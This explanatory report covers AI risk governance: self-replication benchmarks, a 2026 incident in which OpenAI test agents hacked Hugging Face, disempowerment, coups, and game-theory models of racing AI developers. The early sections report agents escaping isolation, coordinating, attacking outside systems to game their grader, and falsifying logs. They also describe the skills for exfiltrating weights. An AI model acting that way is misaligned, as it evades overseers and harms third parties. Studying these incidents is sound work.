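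A model could also copy its own weights to outside computers and keep running there, where its developer could not switch it off. AISI's *RepliBench* uses 86 tasks to measure the skills this would take: obtaining money and computing power, copying the weights out, starting the copy on new machines and keeping it running. The first five models AISI tested could rent computers from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and extract weights protected by simple security. They struggled with the identity checks that many companies require of customers. AISI judged that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

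AISI's latest published results, for five leading models in the third quarter of 2025, show further improvement in several of these skills, but "only in controlled, simplified environments". Success at separate tasks does not show that a model could complete the whole sequence against a company trying to stop it, or that it would attempt to. The results are also old for this field and predate the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

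### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible for that attack and did not intend to. The company was measuring how well several models could break into software, and had given them weaker safeguards than its customers' versions to see what they could do. The tests used many agents, which are copies of a model that work on their own with software tools. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

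According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had already got round such restrictions during training in May. One internal team noticed some of this late that month. In early July, after a system failure, security staff fixed the weaknesses they knew of. Those in charge did not realise that agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were in contact again and had regained access to the internet. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained passwords and some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to it until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

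OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete as intended, so they looked for ways to deceive the program that scored their work. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI places more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions online, but it also describes agents that already had an answer and kept going because they thought the program would check how they had found it. The program did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

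METR's findings are limited because its team spent six days at OpenAI, studied mainly one week of events, and relied on AI tools it calls "often-unreliable" to read the enormous records. OpenAI could also remove confidential material, though METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where its report noted otherwise.

Neither report describes a plan to escape human control for its own sake. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood saw the behaviour as a pursuit of test scores rather than a longer-term scheme. That is reassuring about the agents' aims, but it also means that a system can do damage outside a test without hostile aims. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

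OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that capable agents can now get round technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered. It also found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in such tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made both estimates after it knew what to look for, so they may be too favourable. Still, they suggest that OpenAI protected the public better from its released models than from the ones it was testing.

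After discovering the attack, OpenAI shut the tests down, isolated the main model's weights and temporarily paused some training. These steps could stop further damage, but they could not undo the leak of some private data, which agents had already copied from Hugging Face into a public collection. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during one of AISI's security tests. When METR called for independent investigations of such events, it had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

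### How the least careful developer decides for everyone

When several developers can each take an irreversible step, the one that most underestimates the danger may decide for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, analyses a group whose members all want the best for everyone, judge separately whether an action would be good, and can each take it alone. Even in such a group, somebody will act too often, because one overly optimistic member is enough.

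Suppose a system is too dangerous to release, and each of five groups able to release it has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one group releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty groups, the chance is about 88%. Reducing that to 10% would require each group's chance of error to be only about 0.5%.

Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their judgments are not independent. They are more likely to be right or wrong together, which means each additional developer adds less risk than calculated here. But the calculation also assumes that everyone is trying to do the right thing. A group that expects to profit from release, or does not care about the danger, is much more likely to go ahead.

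The curse does the most harm when a single mistake cannot be undone. A company that wrongly releases a hosted model can withdraw it when others point out the danger, but it cannot recall open weights. Bostrom and his co-authors proposed that actors in this position should give weight to one another's judgement before acting. If the five groups in the example released a system only when at least three of them thought it safe, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 41% to less than 1%.

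Giving every group a veto would reduce that chance further, but it would also block more safe systems. If each of the five groups had a 10% chance of judging a safe system dangerous, at least one would block it 41% of the time. Anthropic in effect accused the US government of this kind of mistake over Fable 5.

### The case for gradual release

Supporters of gradual release accept that developers will make mistakes and want them to happen while the systems are still weak. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports this view. The company's tests missed the model's sycophancy, but users exposed it within days, and OpenAI then added tests for it to its launch process. Keeping every system secret until it seemed perfect would also be dangerous, because the public would eventually meet a far more capable system without any experience of earlier ones.

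A developer can also release one system in stages. Anthropic's Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. If a limited release goes badly, the developer can end it before it affects many people. It makes sense to release open weights last.

Gradual release teaches people something only if they notice a failure and have time to act on it. OpenAI did not act in time on the signs it saw in May, and future failures may be harder to see. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. They did this to fool the grading program, but the same ability could mislead people investigating a failure.

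People must also still be able to make repairs. If they need to learn from ten failures before they can control a system well, and each failure has an independent 1% chance of being beyond repair, they have about a 90% chance of getting through all ten. If the chance of irreparable damage is 20% per failure, that falls to about 11%. The risk of irreparable damage is likely to grow as systems become better at keeping themselves running.

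Gradual release is therefore a good policy while failures resemble the GPT-4o update, or even the attack on Hugging Face. It fails if people cannot repair the first serious failure, such as a system taking control of its own copies, or an attack with open weights that kills a large part of humanity. Smaller failures beforehand would help only if they revealed the fault that causes the large one. In Planned Obsolescence, an investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

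## If every system obeys its owner, is the outcome good?

Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, people could still lose control of their future. This could happen slowly, as companies and governments stop needing human work and consent, or suddenly, if one system gave its owner power nobody else could match. Many measures against one danger make the other worse.

### How people could lose influence gradually

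*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, it argues, is that none of these systems can run without people. This is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen one that could.

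In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies pay people because they need their work, and they make things for people who have money to spend. A coffee drinker depends on farmers, drivers and baristas she doesn't know. They serve her because she can pay, usually with money she earned by doing something useful for others. If AI does the work more cheaply, most households lose the income that gives companies a reason to serve them.

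Governments have likewise needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them a reason to educate people and extend political rights. States funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. The same could happen with a government funded by taxes from AI companies. It could also use AI to police protests, so it would no longer have to worry about its own forces refusing orders.

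Until now, ideas have needed living people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and respond to most of what circulates, an idea could spread without doing people any good.

Competition pushes companies and states towards this result even if nobody wants it. Suppose two companies sell the same machine part for $100. Each spends $94 to make it, including $6 for human managers who approve prices and contracts. One company replaces its managers with an AI system that always obeys its owner and costs $1 per part. This cuts its costs to $89, so it can lower its price to $93 and still earn $4 on each part. The other company must match that price and lose $1 on each part, or lose its customers. Unless some customers will pay extra for human management, it has to dismiss its managers or close.

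The company that kept its managers would win instead if their judgement saved more than $5 per part compared with the AI system's. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, relies on the same condition in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay that gives his own views. He expects managers to give up control if human involvement "serves only to slow the business down". A law could also keep the managers in place, but only if it bound every serious competitor.

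The outcome might look good at first. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from earlier economic work, wages rise while people still do the tasks that machines cannot, then collapse before automation is complete. People might also grow richer while directing an ever smaller share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if people can no longer afford basic goods, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

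Losses in one area would also make the others harder to defend. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence governments and public attitudes. Companies that gain from replacing people could do the same with far more money.

The argument depends on AI improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption they share. If progress stopped while human judgement still added value, companies would have a reason to keep paying people for it.

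### Automated industries and selection among AIs

The AI researcher Andrew Critch writes about multipolar failure, a disaster that results when many powerful actors interact and nobody controls the whole. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario he published with Stuart Russell in 2023. In it, companies automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals are faster. Eventually these companies get everything they need from one another. Since this "production web" needs no human workers or customers, no company in it has a commercial reason to protect people.

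Critch thinks such an economy could kill everyone through pollution, resource depletion or war. His personal estimate in 2024 was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, on top of the risk from other causes. His scenario requires machines to run mines, power stations and factories with almost no human help, which is much harder than automating office work.

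Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, a way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. Developers produce many versions, build new ones from those that did well and abandon the rest. Suppose 1% of AI agents tend to exaggerate their own success, and this gives them a 10% advantage each month in how often businesses copy them. They would make up about half of all agents within four years, even though nobody wanted dishonest agents.

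Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AI systems, but breeders have used selection to make cattle and dogs more docile. The traits that spread depend on what the people doing the selecting can see and reward. If they see only profits or test scores, a system that merely appears obedient may do as well as one that is.

The three arguments therefore call for different remedies. Hendrycks's argument is about changes in the AI systems themselves, so better ways to check their honesty and obedience would help. Such checks would help much less with the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which obedient systems make people unnecessary to their own institutions. Critch's scenario could also happen with systems that obey their companies perfectly, and preventing it would require regulating the industries as a whole.

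### One owner with unmatched power

An owner whose system is far more capable than anyone else's might escape competition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-making authority at the top a singleton, which could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. Either could end the competition that pushes people aside, but nobody outside a dictatorship would be strong enough to correct it.

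In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how someone might use AI to seize power. Anyone seizing power has always needed other people to cooperate, but AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse. The paper warns about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties that insiders build into systems others trust, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

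In such a coup, the danger is that the systems obey. A safer military system would refuse an unlawful order, even from the head of state, so it would not always obey its owner. Somebody would have to decide in advance which orders it should refuse, and whoever did so would also hold great power.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told CBS in September that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He suggested joint oversight by several democracies and said this would take years to build. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, which quotes the interview, objects that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build the technology at all.

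Protection against one danger often comes at the expense of protection against the other:

- **Spreading powerful AI widely** makes it harder for one owner to dominate. It also creates more rivals under pressure to hand decisions to machines, and more people who could take an irreversible step by mistake.
- **Restricting it to a few trusted organisations** reduces that pressure but gives those organisations great power. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* raises this objection to the remedies Ball proposed in a lecture at Harvard in October. On this hostile account, they would end in "a government-run monopoly".
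- **Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI** would prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

Some policies avoid the worst of this conflict. Requiring every large company to have people approve its main decisions would weaken the pressure to delegate without giving any company a monopoly. But a government would have to be strong enough to enforce the rule, and companies abroad could ignore it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries limit AI and others do not, the countries whose people have the least influence may end up with the strongest economies.

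### Could people notice and resist?

If people lose influence gradually, they may have time to respond. Many would own shares in the AI economy, and AI advisers could warn them of the loss. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and want people to have AI delegates that represent their interests faithfully and remain competitive. Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that the safety organisation Apollo Research has also called for reports to the government on how far the relevant work has been automated.

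This reply works only if people who see the problem can act together. A shareholder who dislikes the overall trend still earns more if her own company delegates, so good advice alone won't get shareholders to act together. The reply also works only if owners keep their power. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, points out that England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. People who own no capital would have even less to bargain with. An owner who accepts every recommendation from a loyal adviser has in practice handed over the decision.

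Redesigning institutions could help if people start while they still have influence. Governments could require human approval in courts and ministries, insist on laws that people can understand, and subsidise human participation in important industries. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because companies gain more from evading a limit when it costs them more to comply.

Norway gives some reason for hope. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, so a government can have a large income from something other than its citizens' work and remain accountable to them. But Norway still needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and no country has yet shown that democracy can survive without that need.

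Another proposal is to have AI systems check one another. As Mowshowitz describes it, the computer scientist Boaz Barak would use trustworthy systems to monitor the rest and keep untrustworthy ones too weak to endanger the world. The trustworthy systems would have to stay ahead and avoid sharing the faults of those they watch. The Hugging Face attack casts doubt on whether they would avoid shared faults, since hundreds of agents joined it, although others refused. Barak himself thinks people will lose control on the present path. His plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz notes that he does not know a good way to set one. Even if the monitoring worked, it would do little for the human managers in the two-company example, because neither company's AI had done anything wrong.

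AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects much of the premise. It expects AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. It also expects people and organisations to keep control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. The paper considers superintelligence, as usually defined, incoherent, and does not claim to know what comes after the world it describes. Some adoption has been much faster. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. An AI developer writing software is an unusually easy case, so this is weak evidence of how soon hospitals or courts will change.

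### The dispute over handing authority to AI

By late 2026 the heads of the AI companies were arguing about this in public. Ball claimed that many people in the industry had quietly accepted the end of human primacy, which he called the "silent consensus". Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, rejected that view.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published the essay *Superintelligence is Arriving*. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him: "we should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI". He found it hard to imagine people controlling a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field, or one that improved itself without limits. He criticised the "lazy" idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. He wanted technology that gives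 everyone more agency, which he thought would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he did not say whether Meta was on that path.

Three days later, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei believed people would and should safely hand authority over to AI instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* notes that the report relied on unnamed sources and that Anthropic disputed it. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", even if autocrats decided faster or better.

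Amodei's critics could point to two earlier remarks reported by The Straits Times. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and give orders to people, and in February 2026 he spoke of turning life-critical cases over to AI. But predicting that AI will lead does not mean he wants it to, and he distinguishes between letting AI govern and letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He favours many uses of AI for such tasks, with limits on letting it build its successors.

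That distinction answers the charge that he wants AI to rule, but gradual disempowerment is still a danger. A minister may have one AI system draft a law, another assess its effects and a third advise on whether to sign it. Even though the minister has delegated only tasks, there may be little left for the minister to decide.

Military command raises the same problem. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions that use AI, though VOA reports that no written statement included this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. A person would still give the order, but might not have the time or knowledge to question the recommendation behind it.

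On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz sees no better alternative to a handover once superintelligence exists, and would rather nobody built it. A low enough limit could avoid that situation. But Altman and Brockman also value competition between companies as a protection against concentrated power, and a company that was alone in respecting the limit could lose its place to one that did not.

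## Does competition force developers to cut safety?

Competition gives AI developers a reason to cut safety, but it does not always force them to. Whether it does depends largely on how much speed they gain by taking risks and whether they can see and respond to what their rivals do. In the newest formal models, companies that care only about profit can sometimes hold one another to a safe pace, but only when the danger is severe, and even then they may race.

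### A race with a single decision

The best-known model of the race dynamic is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

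A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ matters because a team can add at most one point to its score by giving up safety. If μ is 10, capability nearly always decides the race. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat a fully careful rival by taking enough risk.

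Armstrong and colleagues found that the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, depends on what the teams know.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is plausible because AI researchers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. All teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, because it expects s from its own AI and s(1 − e) from a rival's, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by εse/μ. But the cut also makes its AI more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. These two effects cancel at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If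 μ is at least en, the teams choose total safety and there is no risk.

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', its chance of being the strongest is (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. A small cut in safety moves it past rivals who are slightly more capable, so it cuts safety until the gain from extra wins equals the added risk. This gives a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks. They rarely win, so they seldom suffer the consequences of poor precautions, and cutting safety considerably improves their small chance of winning. The strongest team still wins, because its extra safety never cancels its whole advantage in capability. The danger comes from races in which even the strongest team is weak. The probability of disaster is 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

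If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the strongest team's lead Δ over the second. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then succeed with about that probability, whereas it can expect a payoff of s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is at most Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. A leader with a narrow lead must therefore take large risks to keep it. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e. If μ is larger, the probability also includes the added term (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ), because some leaders are far enough ahead to choose total safety.

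With μ = 2, these formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Their own capability | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

If each of two teams knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/2. The stronger team has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and a disaster happens one time in three. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, and averages about 0.58. Adding a third team would raise the risk in the first row from zero to one in three.

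With five teams, the risks come from a coordination failure. If all five took full precautions, each would have a 20% chance of winning with an AI that works. In the equilibrium without information, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and that chance falls to 8%. Every team would be better off if all took full precautions, but any one team could then gain by cutting its own safety a little.

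Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger in this model because a team can use it only to decide how much risk to take. The risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but whether it is higher when they know only their own or everyone's depends on the conditions. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but can lower it when capability matters a great deal. If μ is 4, e is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because all five are unlikely to be weak at once.

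Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful remedies were to reduce enmity between teams, for instance through joint projects or shared discoveries, and to encourage teams to merge. In their model, halving enmity cuts the risk for five uninformed teams from 0.60 to 0.20. Mergers would also concentrate power, a danger the model leaves out.

### How much speed does safety cost?

Each team in the 2013 model makes one decision and cannot revise it. A real developer may slow down after finding alarming behaviour in its own system, as OpenAI did for a time after the attack on Hugging Face, or after seeing a rival slow down. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting safety slightly in response to the others, but they did not model this process or let teams learn about the danger during it.

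The model's assumption that a team can always achieve total safety by accepting a lower score is too optimistic, because nobody knows how to do that for a superintelligence. The model's zero probability of disaster for two uninformed teams depends on this assumption.

The conclusion also rests on the assumption that precautions slow development. If a safer system also sells better or breaks down less often, a developer that cuts safety may fall behind its competitors. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) examined this question in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* while working at OpenAI. Careful development takes money and time for tests and research, and it may mean giving up a profitable product. But careless companies can lose customers, face lawsuits and bring regulation on their industry.

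Askell and colleagues thought the incentives to make a product safe were weaker for AI than for most products. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot easily reward the safer one. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. In a disaster on the scale that worries the pessimists, almost none of the people harmed would be customers, and there might be no working court to award them damages.

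Developers also need an advantage from being first to have a reason to race, and Askell and colleagues admitted that they had assumed one. The first company into a market can win customers who find it hard to switch, and can secure scarce staff and computers. Later entrants can copy its research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries have found that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If the same is true in AI, companies have less reason to hurry. An intelligence explosion would give them more reason, since a small lead could then grow until nobody else could catch up.

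AI companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead rather than race to a finish line. This would still reward speed when the gap between them is small. A company with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed, but its lead protects the public only if it uses the extra time for precautions.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

The AI race may be an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. The two games can look alike from outside because both can end with everyone racing.

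The difference can come down to the order of two payoffs. Suppose two companies each choose to be careful or hasty:

| A company's choice and its rival's | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, rival careful | 3 | 4 |
| Hasty, rival careful | 4 | 3 |
| Hasty, rival hasty | 2 | 2 |
| Careful, rival hasty | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so trust does not help. Even a company that was certain its rival would be careful would still rush, to get a payoff of 4 instead of 3. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) notes in its summary of the standard games that the assurance game has two equilibria, one with both companies careful and one with both hasty, and that reaching the better one takes trust.

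Given the payoffs in the table, a company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability p can expect 4p from being careful and 3p + 2(1 − p) from being hasty. Being careful is the better choice only if p is above two thirds. If two companies each think the other is 60% likely to be careful, both will be hasty, even though each would prefer that both were careful.

Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make cooperation between developers more likely, and each corresponds to a quantity in this calculation:

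- Developers trust one another, which raises p.
- They gain a lot when everyone is careful.
- A careful developer loses little if others let it down.
- A hasty developer gains little while others are careful.
- Everyone loses heavily when everyone is hasty.

For example, if the careful company got 1 instead of 0 when its rival rushed, the trust needed would fall from two thirds to one half. Lowering each company's payoff from 2 to 1 when both rush would have the same effect, so a greater danger can make cooperation easier if both companies recognise it. Reducing the reward for rushing ahead of a careful rival can do more, because it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Askell and colleagues therefore suggested correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, opening more of it to oversight, doing some research jointly, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards.

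Some heads of AI companies describe their situation as an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to pause, and it risks nothing by promising to join a pause that nobody expects.

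In Fudenberg and Koh's model of this problem, the level of danger determines whether each firm would stop if its rival did. Two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop for good, and every advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If another month of work would raise all of a firm's future profits by 2% and carries a 1% chance of ending them, the firm continues even if its rival has stopped. Once the risk is high enough compared with the extra profit, each firm wants to stop if the other does. The same industry could therefore start in a race that no amount of trust would end and later reach a point where the firms would stop if they trusted each other to do so.

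### When profit-seeking firms slow down

In the July model, a firm that stops can never start again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) removes that restriction. Each of two firms sets its speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the same hazard of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the hazard may grow as the leader moves further above the threshold.

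A firm's profit rises at rate α as its own capability grows and falls at rate β as its rival's grows, with α larger than β. If both firms race, their profits grow at rate α − β. If both pace, meaning they keep level with the safety threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β). Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to profit growth but exposes the firms to the hazard. Joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing when the hazard is at least as large as this extra growth. If the hazard changes over time, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

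Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed, the firms discount future profits at 15% a year, and the hazard is constant whenever the leader is above the threshold. Racing then adds 5 percentage points to yearly profit growth, compared with pacing. If racing also carries a hazard of 8% a year, two firms that start level at the threshold can each expect profits worth 7.7 times their current yearly profit from racing and 10 times from pacing.

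This does not settle what they will do. A firm that slows down while its rival races regardless gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is 10 percentage points in the example. That is more than the 5 points each firm gives up when both slow down, because a firm that slows alone still suffers the full damage from its rival's progress. Racing is therefore an equilibrium as long as the effective hazard is no more than (1 − g)α, and the two cutoffs create three regions:

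| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% a year | Pacing only |

At 8% a year, the example falls in the middle region. Suppose one firm is at the safety threshold with a lead that took half a year of full-speed work to build. It slows to the safe pace, and its rival takes a year to catch up. If the rival then paces too, slowing down is worth 9.5 times the leader's current profit. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again, slowing down is worth only about 7.5 times current profit, slightly less than the 7.7 from racing all along. Pacing is an equilibrium because each firm can expect the other to join in. But a firm that expects its rival to race will race too, so the higher payoff from joint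 pacing is not enough on its own to make firms pace.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that the threat of a race can keep firms at a safe pace. Each firm keeps to that pace as long as the other always has, and races forever after any departure. This works if firms observe each other perfectly, as they do in the main version of the model. In practice, a false alarm could start the race that the threat is meant to prevent. A firm that wanted to forgive mistakes would also have to convince its rival that it would not forgive a real breach.

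Faster safety research helps in this model because firms give up less speed by keeping to the safe pace. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. Patience can also help when the hazard grows as the race goes on, because firms that give more weight to the distant future have more reason to avoid that hazard.

In the model, firms that have already raced far beyond the threshold have less reason to pause, because the systems they have built would continue to create risk during a pause until safety caught up. In the example, two evenly matched firms would pause if safety needed no more than about 2.3 years to catch up, and would keep racing if it needed longer. Firms that delay a pause can therefore lose their incentive to slow down when they are furthest beyond what anyone can handle safely.

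The cutoffs are also far too high for everyone else. Firms in the example always race if the hazard is just below 5% a year, even though 5% a year means a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. They accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about harm to society would slow down sooner.

In the model, an accident that kills no one can still count as a disaster if it leads governments to close the industry permanently, because the effect on profits is the same. A credible threat of closure could therefore give firms a reason to slow down at lower levels of danger to the public. But if people gradually lost their influence while AI companies remained profitable, firms in the model would have no reason to slow down.

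### Is it better for rivals to see each other's progress?

In the 2013 model, information about capabilities usually increases the danger, while in September's model it makes pacing easier. The results differ because the 2013 race is one-shot, so a leader who learns that a rival is close behind can use that information only to decide how much safety to give up. In September's model, firms choose their speed continually. If one firm speeds up, its rival can see this and speed up too, so the first firm has less to gain from breaking the safe pace.

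Fudenberg and Koh tested this by assuming that firms see each other's progress only after a lag, when a new model reaches customers. A firm that secretly starts racing can then build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead in the race that follows. The lag matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. In the example, with hazards held constant, the longest lag their formula allows is about eight years at a hazard of 8% a year, about two years at 6%, and about five months at 5.2%.

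They concluded that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators such as METR work inside them. Such commitments are probably needed more than their calculation suggests, because they assumed that a model creates neither profit nor risk until the company deploys it. The attack on Hugging Face came from models under test, and companies already use unreleased models to speed up their own research.

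Transparency can backfire even when firms can respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, each of which suspects that the other will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster, and if it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Suppose trust is moderate and a firm can find out within a week whether its rival has stopped. It loses little by waiting for proof before it stops too, but if both firms wait, neither stops. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early. Even faster monitoring restores it, because a firm that stops first can then count on its rival to respond promptly.

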